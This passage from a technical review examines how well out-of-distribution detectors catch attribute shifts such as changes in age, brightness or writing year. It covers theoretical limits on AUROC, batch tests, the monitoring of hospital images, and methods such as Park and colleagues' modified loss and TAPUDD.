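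$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)_{1,\dots,\,l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)_{l/2+1,\dots,\,l}$$

For each image, the researchers measured the distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image separately in each half. They grouped each set of distances into eight levels, which makes 64 combinations. The split seems to separate content from style fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly from the content half alone, compared with 70.1% from the full features and 7.3% from the style half.

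A second set contains images generated in 51 styles, including papercut and pixel art, because ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style. The table shows the average change in a detector's AUROC, in points, for each additional level.

| Score | Content, real images | Style, real images | Style, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
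| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +1.7 |

On real images, a larger change of style makes all four detectors slightly worse. The paper suggests that unusual style makes it harder for the network to extract the content. On generated images, a larger change improves detection, perhaps because a papercut is so different from a photograph that the style itself looks unfamiliar. Detection may therefore get worse with mild changes of style and better with drastic ones. But generated images also carry traces of the generator, and a given level of style change may not be comparable between the two sets.

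These slopes are only indirect evidence about attribute shift, because most of the images show objects from outside the 1,000 training classes. The combination closest to attribute shift is a very small change of content with a large change of style. The benchmark has almost no real images of this kind. It has 472,201 at the lowest level of both, but with content still at its lowest level, it has only nine at style level 7 and none at level 8. The generated set has 5,000 images for every combination, so it would be better for studying this one. Even there, "style" covers artistic style, lighting and image processing, but not attributes such as age.

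### The ceiling set by overlap

When a shift is small, even the best possible detector may perform near chance. No detector can tell which group an input came from if the input is equally likely to have come from either.

The total variation distance, which earlier limited detectors that see only the features, also limits every possible detector if one applies it to the inputs themselves. Call this distance $t$. Each group is then a mixture in which a share $1-t$ comes from a distribution common to both groups and a share $t$ comes from the group's own distribution. Now draw one familiar and one shifted input. With probability $(1-t)^2$, both come from the common part, and any detector ranks them correctly only half the time. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly,

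$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

The AUROC can be at most 59.5% when the distance $t$ is 0.1, and at most 87.5% when it is 0.5. Conversely, an AUROC of $A$ implies that $t$ is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$. ODIN's AUROC of 90.7% for one-year-olds therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.57 between the photographs of one-year-olds and those of 26-year-olds. A low AUROC does not imply that the distance is small, because the detector may be poor.

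The best possible detection score could easily be low for neighbouring ages, because some people of 25 look 30 and others look 20. Suppose that apparent age varies around real age with a standard deviation of four years, and that a photograph holds no other clue to age. The distance between 25- and 26-year-olds is then 0.10, so no method can exceed 59.5%, even with a larger network or more training photographs.

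UTKFace is an exception because DEX assigned most of its age labels from the pixels alone. A copy of DEX could in principle separate images labeled "25" from those labeled "26" well, so overlap is probably not the main reason for the near-chance results on UTKFace. If a hospital calculated ages from dates of birth, overlap would limit how well any detector could separate adjacent ages.

### From AUROC to a hit rate

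A user needs to know how many shifted inputs the detector will catch, and AUROC alone does not determine that. Suppose the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the worst case, every shifted input scores just inside it, so the detector catches none of them. The AUROC is still about 95%, because each shifted input looks more unusual than 95% of familiar inputs.

To convert one figure into the other, one has to assume a shape for the scores. The usual choice, as in the earlier estimates, is two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random shifted score and a random familiar score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

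$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

A 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the familiar mean, which gives

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

An AUROC of 62.4% corresponds to catching about 12% of shifted inputs, 80% to about 32%, and 90.7% to about 59%. Stricter thresholds reduce these shares sharply. If the user accepts only 1% false alarms, the detector with an AUROC of 80% catches just 13%.

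Park and colleagues' measured hit rates show how far the assumption can be trusted:

| Score and shifted inputs | AUROC (%) | Hit rate from the formula (%) | Measured hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ages 17–18 | 62.4 | 12 | 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis, reviews from 2014 | 76.8 | 27 | 25.8 |
| MSP, age 1 | 80.7 | 34 | 12.7 |
| ODIN, X-rays at twice the brightness | 87.1 | 48 | 55.2 |
| ODIN, age 1 | 90.7 | 59 | 47.5 |

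The formula works well for the reviews and badly for MSP on infants, and its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It is good enough for a rough estimate of the hit rate when a paper reports only AUROC. It also explains much of the variation in hit rate between training runs, because a small change in AUROC changes the hit rate a lot when AUROC is high. For the X-rays at three times the normal brightness, the predicted hit rate is 64% when AUROC is one standard deviation below its mean and 93% when it is one standard deviation above.

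### What a batch adds

A detector that is poor on single inputs can still be useful on a group of them. If $n$ scores are independent, their average keeps the same shift $d$, but its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The separation becomes

$$d_n = d\sqrt{n}$$

At an AUROC of 62.4%, $d$ is 0.45 for a single input. For a batch of 50, $d$ grows to 3.16 and the hit rate rises from 12% to about 93%. For batches, the hit rate is the share of shifted batches that raise an alarm, and a false alarm is an unshifted batch that raises one.

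A detector can also pick up much weaker signals from batches, but the batches must be larger. To catch 90% of shifted batches, it needs about 43 inputs per batch at an AUROC of 62.4%, 470 at 53.8% (MSP's AUROC on 21-year-olds) and 6,800 at 51%.

A test on the average score can also detect a shift when the AUROC is below 50%, if it raises an alarm when the average moves in either direction. MSP has an AUROC of 38.9% on the 2014 reviews, but under the same assumptions, a test on about 66 of them would detect nine times in ten that the classifier has become unusually confident.

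The calculation fails in one common case, when only some of the inputs in the batch have shifted. If their share is $p$, the average moves by $pd$ instead of $d$, so the detector needs about $1/p^2$ times as many inputs. With 50 inputs at an AUROC of 62.4%, the hit rate falls to 47% when half of them have shifted and to 9% when a tenth have.

Inputs may also depend on each other, for example because one patient contributes several images or one machine produces them all. If every pair of scores in a batch has correlation $\rho$, the batch is worth only

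$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent inputs. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 inputs count as 8.5, and no batch, however large, counts as more than 10. The hit rate in the example drops to 37%. If the user sets the threshold as though the inputs were independent, the false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 25%.

### Tests on altered and newly collected images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how batch size affects detection. They altered handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with noise, rotation, zoom and other changes, and removed some images of one class. They reduced each image to a few numbers and tested, at a 5% significance level, whether a batch differed from unaltered data.

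The best method used the classifier's own softmax probabilities. For each class, it applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and raised an alarm if any class showed a large enough gap. The method needs no examples of the shift, and it notices both rising and falling confidence. Its detection rates, in per cent, were:

| Images in the batch | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts | 10% of images altered | All images altered |
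|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 32 | 11 | 26 |
| 50 | 14 | 39 | 78 | 24 | 61 |
| 200 | 18 | 42 | 83 | 28 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 66 | 96 | 54 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 76 | 100 | 66 | 86 |

With 50 images, the test detects most large shifts. Small shifts need 10,000 images to be detected about as often as large ones are with 20. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs might be better when only a tenth of the batch has changed. That may be true when each altered image looks very odd, but neither approach works when the attribute shift is weak. In a batch with 45 photographs of 26-year-olds and five of 17-year-olds, the estimates above imply that a single-image detector would flag an average of about 0.6 teenagers and two adults.

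Rabanser and colleagues tested an attribute shift close to those in this field using COIL-100, which shows 100 objects on a turntable from all sides. They used views from one half of the rotation as familiar data and views from the other half as new data. The test detected the difference, although the classifier still recognised the objects. The test also flagged the standard split of the digits dataset, where the sixes in the training half lean slightly to the right.

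Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to detect only shifts that may make a classifier less reliable. Their method, Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the existing one on the training data and disagree with it on a new batch of inputs. The new classifiers can disagree freely if the batch is unfamiliar, but disagreeing is difficult if it resembles the training data, because what they learn from that data largely determines their answers.

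The training loss keeps agreement as the priority. It gives each of the $m$ images in the batch a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right. To decide how much disagreement is suspicious, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on unseen batches of familiar data. One version measures how often the classifiers disagree. Another, shown here, measures how uncertain their combined prediction is:

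| New data | Batch size | Detectron (%) | Softmax test (%) | Mahalanobis variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of similar photographs | 10 | 35 | 7 | 5 |
| | 50 | 92 | 12 | 4 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97 | 16 | 16 |
| | 50 | 100 | 87 | 89 |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 10 | 45 | 13 | 11 |
| | 50 | 100 | 46 | 66 |

Detectron can detect a change of hospital from ten tissue slides, which suggests that this kind of shift can be easy to detect with the right method. It has to train several classifiers for every batch, though Ginsberg and colleagues found that a small number of training steps is often enough. They also mention a classifier trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities. Detectron quickly detected the shift when it was given photographs of people with darker skin, but they give no figures for this test.

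### Monitoring hospital images

A batch from a new hospital may contain the same kinds of patients as the training data, but in different proportions. A single-image detector can't detect this subpopulation shift because no individual image is unusual, but a batch test can still detect the change in proportions.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated attribute shifts with 130,486 photographs of the retina in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. Their classifier for grading diabetic eye disease caught between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly affect how many cases it catches.

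The most successful test trained a separate network to tell images from the original data apart from images of the new data, then checked on held-out images whether it could. This requires many images from the new source, but no diagnoses. After training on 1,000 images from each source, the test had these detection rates:

| The new data contain only | Batch of 10 (%) | Batch of 50 (%) | Batch of 100 (%) | Batch of 500 (%) |
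|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Patients of one ethnicity | 39 | 72 | 84 | 93 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 14 | 47 | 81 | 100 |
| Women | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The detection rates for women are about the same as the false-alarm rate. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the network needed 30,000 training images before it detected the shift 79% of the time in batches of 500. The network can evidently learn the cues, but only from a very large sample, and until it has learned them, a larger batch does not help.

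Koch and colleagues found that shifts towards rare groups were easier to detect. A short calculation accounts for much of this. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the familiar data and all of the new data. Even a detector that recognised the group perfectly could not separate new members from familiar ones, so its AUROC for single images would be at most

$$1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

Women make up 60% of the training images, which gives a ceiling of 70%. Latin American patients make up 69%, for a ceiling of 65%, and patients of African descent make up 8%, for a ceiling of 96%. Consistent with these ceilings, the test needed about 2,000 training images to reliably detect a batch of Latin American patients and 500 to detect a batch of patients of African descent.

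In chest X-rays, the size of the shift needed for detection also depended on which age group increased. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. They gradually raised the proportion of one group and compared 4,000 original images with 4,000 new ones. Their test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%.

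The younger group made up 6% of patients and the older one 62%, so adding older patients changes the mix less. If an increase of a given size means replacing that share of all images with images from the group, it changes the mix about 2.5 times as much for the young as for the old. This leaves part of the sixfold difference unexplained. Young adults' X-rays may also differ more from the average. A group's rarity can't fully explain how easily the test detects an increase, because it detected an increase in inpatients (57% of the total) more easily than one in outpatients (19%).

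Sample size mattered in this study too. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of men, they never got a significant result with 500 images, but with 4,000 they got one at an increase of 40%. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months, and by then its doctors would have used the classifier on all those patients.

Monitoring the classifier's performance would have missed most of these changes. Its average AUROC hardly moved in most of the simulated shifts or when COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020, although the batch test detected the pandemic with some delay. An alarm may therefore point to a harmless change. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines what has changed in chest X-rays, and what action is justified, when different monitors disagree. A stable average can also hide a change within a small group, so *TRIAGE*,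 a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring patient subgroups as well as the total.

Repeated testing makes at least one false alarm more likely. A hospital that tests one batch a week at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Hospitals would need to set the limits of that range to keep false alarms rare without delaying real ones too much. This is harder when successive images are correlated, a case that Rabanser and colleagues left for future work.

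## Methods proposed for detecting attribute shifts

A batch test can reveal that a group of inputs has changed, but a hospital that wants to reject individual bad X-rays needs a better score for single inputs. Park and colleagues tried to improve this score by changing how the classifier is trained, while Dua and colleagues changed only how the detector measures distance. Most other candidate methods come from research on detecting new classes, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to shifts in age or writing style.

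### A training loss that spreads the features out

The Mahalanobis score misses younger faces because they move into the narrow gap between the male and female clusters. Park and colleagues therefore added two terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{dist}} + L_{\text{ent}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The distance term concerns the class means $\mu_k$:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{2\lambda_1}{K(K-1)\sqrt{D}} \sum_{k\neq l} \|\mu_k-\mu_l\|$$

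Here $K$ is the number of classes and $D$ the number of features. Training minimises the total loss, so the weight $\lambda_1$ must be negative for a wider gap to lower it. The paper's main text gives $\lambda_1 < 0$, but its appendix lists 0.1, which would pull the classes together. The appendix presumably omits the sign, since adding the term made the features spread out far more along their main directions.

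On its own, the distance term had an unwanted effect. The network separated the classes along a very small number of directions and used the others less, so shifted inputs ended up near the training data again. The entropy term should prevent this:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\lambda_2 D}{\operatorname{Var}(z_1)+\dots+\operatorname{Var}(z_D)} + \frac{2\lambda_3}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the $i$-th feature, not a class score, and $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$. The variance part shrinks as the features vary more. The decorrelation part penalises pairs of features that carry the same information.

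Park and colleagues chose $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ from 20 combinations without using shifted inputs. They looked for combinations with low values of both parts on the training data, and rejected those that greatly reduced accuracy or left the features as concentrated as the distance term alone did.

### What the added terms do

To check for collapse, they computed the singular values of the face network's features, which measure how much the features vary along each main direction.

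| Training loss | Sum of the two largest | Sum of all the others | Share of the two largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 617 | 786 | 44 |
| With the distance term | 4,482 | 372 | 92 |
| With the distance and entropy terms | 2,961 | 513 | 85 |

Park and colleagues write that the entropy term "effectively alleviated" the problem. This overstates the improvement, because the features are still far more concentrated than under ordinary training. But concentration does not necessarily prevent the Mahalanobis score from detecting a shift, because a direction with little normal variation can still reveal one if the remaining variation is information rather than noise.

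The detection results are much clearer. This table gives the AUROC of the last-layer Mahalanobis score on faces, in per cent:

| Labelled age | Cross-entropy | With distance term | With entropy terms | With all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| 15–16 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| 9–11 | 56.0 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
| 3–4 | 56.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 90.3 |

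For one-year-olds, the distance term alone adds about seven points of AUROC and the entropy terms alone add four, but together they add 39. AUROC keeps rising as the children get younger only with the full loss. The full loss is also more stable, with a standard deviation at age 1 of two points over the five training runs, compared with ten for the distance term alone.

It is less clear why the combination works so well, because the formulas don't quite do what their description suggests. The variance part depends only on the total variance. Two features with variances of 1 and 1 get the same value as two with variances of 2 and 0, so a network can satisfy this part while one feature stays constant. Pushing the classes apart also raises the total variance, even if the features don't vary in any other direction. That leaves the decorrelation part to prevent collapse, but on faces its weight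 was 0.0001. Since no squared correlation exceeds 1 and the sum counts every pair twice, it can add at most 0.0002 to the loss.

There is a loophole too. Suppose the network multiplies every feature by 10 and divides the weights of its last layer by 10. The class scores stay the same, so cross-entropy doesn't change. The distance between the class means grows tenfold and the variance part falls to a hundredth, so the total loss improves. Yet the Mahalanobis score is exactly what it was, because the covariance matrix grows by the same factor as the squared deviations. Measuring the gap between classes in standard deviations would close this loophole:

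$$\Delta^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

This quantity determines whether a point midway between two classes looks far from both. The large gain on faces shows that training did more than rescale the features in practice, but the loss as written does not guarantee that it will.

### Results on faces, reviews and X-rays

The modified loss improved detection and reduced accuracy only slightly. Classifiers trained with it correctly labeled 94.1% of faces, 84.0% of reviews and 92.3% of X-rays, between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points less than the ordinary classifiers.

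On one-year-olds, the modified loss has an AUROC of 90.3%, about the same as ODIN, which reached 90.7% with no change to the training. It beats both MSP and ODIN by about three points from age 3 to 11, and at ages 12 to 14 it is close to MSP and six points above ODIN. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 41.5% of three- and four-year-olds, which raises the four-year-old girl's chance of detection from one in three with ODIN to about two in five. However, its hit rate varies a lot between training runs. At age 1, it averages 46.0% with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with an average of 47.5% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points for ODIN.

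On reviews from 2014, the AUROC barely changes (76.7% against 76.8%). This is expected, because those reviews already lay outside the clusters and a wider gap between the clusters can't help much. But the hit rate rose from 25.8% to 30.2%, so the shape of the score distribution must have changed a little.

On X-rays, the method helps mainly when the images are too dark. At 0.4 times normal brightness, the AUROC rises from 79.5% to 89.8% and the hit rate from 15.4% to 36.0%. At 0.2 times, the hit rate rises from 50.2% to 93.6%. The change is small on overexposed images, and at 1.4 times normal brightness the AUROC falls by four points. The gain on dark images comes mainly from the entropy terms rather than from a wider gap between the classes. At a factor of 0.4, the entropy terms alone raise the AUROC to 88.4%, whereas the distance term alone lowers it to 74.4%.

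The case for the method is therefore its consistency, which shows when one compares AUROC across all three datasets:

| Method | Age 1 | Reviews, 2014 | X-rays, factor 0.4 | X-rays, factor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.7 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 62.5 |
| ODIN | 90.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 87.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 51.2 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 65.8 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 96.6 |
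| SSD+ | 79.7 | 69.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| Modified loss, last layer | 90.3 | 76.7 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Modified loss, all layers | 91.5 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 93.2 |

SSD+, a variant of the SSD detector, comes closest to the modified loss in performance and beats it on X-rays. But its network classified only 71.9% of the unaltered X-rays correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary classifier, so a hospital would give up diagnostic accuracy to detect shifts.

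I would put less weight on the consistency in the table than it seems to deserve, because Park and colleagues developed the method on the same three datasets. They set the weights without shifted data, but they added the entropy term after seeing that the distance term made detection worse in their first experiments. A fairer test would fix the terms and the selection rule, then apply them to a fourth attribute. Dua and colleagues left the modified loss out of their later X-ray tests because they wanted a detector that works on an already trained classifier.

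### Clusters in place of classes

Their method, TAPUDD, replaces the classes in the Mahalanobis score with clusters that it finds in the training features. It models the features as a mixture of $K$ Gaussian clouds, gives each cloud its own centre and covariance matrix, and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest cloud:

$$s_K(x) = -\min_c\; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

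It repeats this for 12 values of $K$, from 1 to 32, and averages the scores, so the user doesn't have to choose a number of clusters. The detector needs only the features, not the labels or the original images, which is useful for hospitals that can't share patients' X-rays.

Using a separate covariance matrix for each class can reveal shifts that a shared matrix misses. In one of Dua and colleagues' synthetic datasets, both features have variance 1, but their correlation is −0.8 in one class and 0.8 in the other. The standard Mahalanobis score pools the two covariance matrices, so the correlations cancel. A point 1.5 units above the first class's centre on both features then has a squared distance of 4.5, inside the cut-off of 6.0 that passes 95% of familiar points. With the class's own matrix, the squared distance is 22.5, because in that class one feature tends to fall when the other rises.

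On X-rays with altered brightness, this flexibility made no difference to the male/female classifier. TAPUDD's AUROC averaged 82.0% over the 20 brightness levels and the ordinary Mahalanobis score averaged 82.1%. The benefit comes when the network predicts a patient's age and there are no classes to measure distances from:

| Brightness factor | Deep ensemble (AUROC, %) | TAPUDD (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
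| 0.2 | 57.0 | 88.8 |
| 0.4 | 51.3 | 66.6 |
| 0.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| 1.6 | 58.6 | 78.6 |
| 2.0 | 75.8 | 91.7 |
| Average of the eight altered levels from 0.2 to 1.8 | 54.7 | 68.9 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 77.8 | 84.3 |

TAPUDD also needs only one trained network, compared with ten for the ensemble. Averaging over cluster counts adds very little to its score, since eight clusters alone reach 84.2%, but it protects the user from an unlucky choice of $K$.

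Dua and colleagues did not test the method on faces or reviews, and faces could be difficult for it. With $K = 1$, a single cluster covers both men and women, and its centre lies between the two groups. A face halfway between them then gets a distance near zero and counts as among the most typical. Larger values of $K$ avoid this but need more data. Dividing 1,282 faces among 32 clusters leaves about 40 per cluster, which is too few because inverting a covariance matrix for 128 features requires at least 129 points.

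For new classes, TAPUDD seems to respond mostly to appearance. With an ImageNet classifier, it separated photographs of textures from familiar images with an AUROC of 97.6%, against 74.5% for MSP. On photographs of plants, TAPUDD reached 70.0% and MSP 87.7%. Dua and colleagues think it is right for TAPUDD to detect textures more easily, because textures look least like ImageNet photographs, but this would not suit someone who mainly wants to detect new species.

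### Combining confidence and distance

Since confidence works on younger faces and distance works on later reviews, an obvious step is to use both. ViM, the detector that combines features with class scores, does so in a single formula, which Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give as

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = -\alpha\,\|f(x)^{\perp}\| + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

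Here $f(x)^{\perp}$ is the part of the features outside the main directions of the familiar data, $z_j$ is again a class score, and $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The second term is negative energy. On the Amazon reviews, the two terms would probably move the score in opposite directions, because the later reviews lie further out, which lowers the score, and have larger class scores, which raise it.

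Flagging an input when either ODIN or the Mahalanobis score crosses its threshold avoids this cancellation. If each threshold allows 2.5% false alarms, this rule would catch about 48% of one-year-olds and 20% of the 2014 reviews, according to the bell-curve conversion from AUROC to hit rate. By the same calculation, the better single score would catch 59% and 27%, but the user would have to know beforehand which score suits the shift. The modified loss would catch 58% and 27%. Combining the two existing scores therefore provides much of the modified loss's consistency without retraining, but with a hit rate seven to ten percentage points lower. The conversion overestimated ODIN's real hit rate on infants, so these figures are useful only for comparing methods.

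### Tests on other label-preserving shifts

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurements in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They ran 21 detectors on an ImageNet classifier and treated images from eight covariate shifts as out-of-distribution. The shifts range from damaged photographs to newly collected ones of the same classes, but none is a change of age or year. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the detectors.

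| Score | Damaged photographs | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Newly collected photographs | Images from the BigGAN generator | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 | 41.4 | 68.0 |
| MSP with fitted temperature | 86.3 | 83.8 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 87.0 | 58.6 | 42.4 | 69.0 |
| PLF | 84.7 | 86.3 | 58.1 | 54.0 | 71.2 |
| ViM | 84.9 | 87.9 | 57.3 | 38.3 | 69.8 |
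| KNN | 85.0 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 68.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 69.1 | 69.8 | 51.7 | 32.9 | 59.2 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 46.7 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 28.8 | 45.4 |
| Gram matrices | 88.0 | 81.8 | 55.6 | 31.5 | 67.9 |

MSP with a fitted temperature has the best average of the detectors. It would lose its advantage on the face network, which has only two classes, because temperature can't change the ranking in that case. ViM's combined score is less than one point better than energy. On the newly collected photographs, the mildest of these four shifts, no detector in the study exceeded 59%.

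PLF, the new method, belongs to a family called feature shaping. Such a method passes each feature through a fixed function before the network computes its class scores, for example one that cuts off unusually large values. Mondal and colleagues derive the function from an objective. If $Z$ is a feature, $\tilde{Z}$ its reshaped version and $Y$ records whether the input is familiar, they minimise

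$$-D_{\text{KL}} + \alpha\left[\,I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{Z};Y)\,\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the reshaped features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so the bracket favours a compressed feature that keeps the information needed for detection. The best function depends on the assumed distribution of unfamiliar features. PLF therefore uses a flexible function made of three straight lines, with seven parameters, and tunes it on a sample that includes 1,763 images of new classes.

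PLF averages 2.2 points more than energy, but about two-thirds of that gain comes from the BigGAN images. It is slightly worse than energy on renditions. It applies the same function to every feature, so it can't single out the few features that vary with age.

Guglielmo and Masana propose a shaping method with nothing to tune. It sorts an input's features by size, then replaces the largest with the average largest value in the familiar data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This improved detection with the energy score on all four of their standard benchmarks for new classes. But it might do badly at detecting a change in brightness. If brightening an image doubled every feature, the order would stay the same and the method would produce identical features for both images. Guglielmo and Masana did not measure this, because they used covariate shifts only to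 check accuracy or as part of the familiar data.

### Earlier layers and general-purpose encoders

Summing the Mahalanobis score over all layers raised Park and colleagues' AUROC on X-rays at twice the normal brightness from 85.8% to 96.6%, a larger gain than the modified loss gave. Early layers respond to pixel-level properties, so they should detect brightness changes well. But the same sum did not help on reviews and made little difference on dark X-rays. When combined with the modified loss, it lowered the AUROC at 0.4 times the normal brightness from 89.8% to 67.2%, and the result varied by 18 points between runs.

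Other evidence on intermediate layers is just as mixed. Guglielmo and Masana cite their earlier paper, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), among works that found these layers effective. But when they applied their new method to one layer at a time, intermediate layers noticeably outperformed the last layer only on CIFAR-10. In Mondal and colleagues' tests, the Gram-matrix score, which also uses several layers, performed best on damaged photographs, while the multi-layer Mahalanobis score had the lowest average of the 21 detectors. How a detector combines the layers apparently matters at least as much as whether it uses them.

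A detector could also use the features of a large general-purpose model instead of the classifier's. Such a model has not learned to discard age or writing style to suit one task. With text, a language model's original features detected a new source much better than its fine-tuned ones. For faces, one could compute features for the photographs of 26-year-olds with DINOv2 or CLIP and measure how far a new photograph's features are from them.

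However, these models also keep other information, such as pose, background and lighting. In the earlier calculation, a large shift in one of 128 features gave the Mahalanobis score an AUROC of about 75%. With 768 features, a common size for such models, the same shift gives 61%. The extra features help only if the attribute changes many of them. Estimating their covariance from about 1,300 photographs would also add error.

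CLIP can compare images with text, so a user could check whether a photograph matches "a photo of a child" better than "a photo of a 26-year-old" and ignore everything else in the features. This requires the user to decide beforehand that age is the attribute that matters.

### Estimating the attribute directly

If the attribute is known in advance, the simplest method is to measure it and compare the result with the training range. For brightness, this requires no learning. If the average brightness of ordinary X-rays varied by 20% around its mean, average brightness alone would detect images at 0.6 times the normal level with an AUROC of 96%, whereas the Mahalanobis score reached 64.5% and the modified loss 74.6%.

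Detecting a shift in age requires a separate model that estimates age from the photograph. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years, the detector can pass 95% of 26-year-olds by flagging anyone whose estimated age is below 18.2 or above 33.8. The table compares the resulting hit rates with those that Park and colleagues measured for their modified loss. The last column is for a user who checks 20 attributes and divides the same 5% of false alarms among them.

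| Age | Modified loss, measured (%) | Age check, estimated (%) | Age check as one of 20, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7.9 | 24 | 4 |
| 17–18 | 11.1 | 57 | 18 |
| 15–16 | 17.1 | 75 | 35 |
| 3–4 | 41.5 | Over 99 | Over 99 |

Even as one check among 20, the age check should find more teenagers than the modified loss did. The comparison is somewhat biased in the age check's favor, because its results are estimates based on an assumed error, while the modified loss was tested on real photographs. Results from Dua and colleagues suggest that such accuracy is realistic at least for hand X-rays, where their network predicted patients' ages with an average error of 0.8 years. If a sex classifier had trained only on 10- to 12-year-olds, an age check with that error could pass 95% of ten-year-olds and flag about 91% of seven-year-olds.

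An age estimator has to learn from people of many ages, but developers often can't train the classifier on those same people because the labels it needs are scarcer than age labels. For example, a hospital may have thousands of children's X-rays with recorded ages but few with a confirmed diagnosis.

The age estimator can also receive inputs unlike its training data. An estimator trained on normally exposed X-rays may misjudge age from an overexposed one, and the age check could then pass a child or flag an adult. Checking brightness first would prevent this error, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

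A general score can run alongside the checks to cover attributes that nobody listed, but it uses part of the false-alarm allowance. If the age check and the Mahalanobis score were each allowed a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the age check's estimated hit rate on 17- and 18-year-olds would fall from 57% to 45%.

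## Whether a known class with an unfamiliar attribute should be flagged

When a network trained on 26-year-olds receives inputs from children, an age check can flag most of them, but the network may have classified many of them correctly. Researchers disagree about whether flagging the correctly classified ones is a success or a mistake. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues trace detection researchers' interest in covariate shift to *Generalized ODIN*, which treated every input with such a shift as out-of-distribution. Later work either treats all of these inputs as in-distribution or flags only the ones that the classifier gets wrong.

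### Flagging every shift

Park and colleagues observe that classifiers become unreliable on inputs from a changed distribution. If the change is gradual, accuracy can decline for a long time before anyone notices. Their example is a system that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. If its training data end in 2021, the notes it receives will contain more new terms and writing habits every year. They add that a flag can lead staff to fix the cause, for example by resetting an X-ray machine when an image looks unusually bright.

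The argument from repair is the most convincing, but it depends on the attribute. If the machine caused the shift, resetting it corrects every later image, so a few flags are enough. A patient's age can't be corrected, so a detector that flags children will keep flagging them until someone retrains the classifier. Park and colleagues accept that flagging isn't always best. They say that one may prefer to train a classifier to cope with the shift if it handles online images, where conditions vary and errors do little harm.

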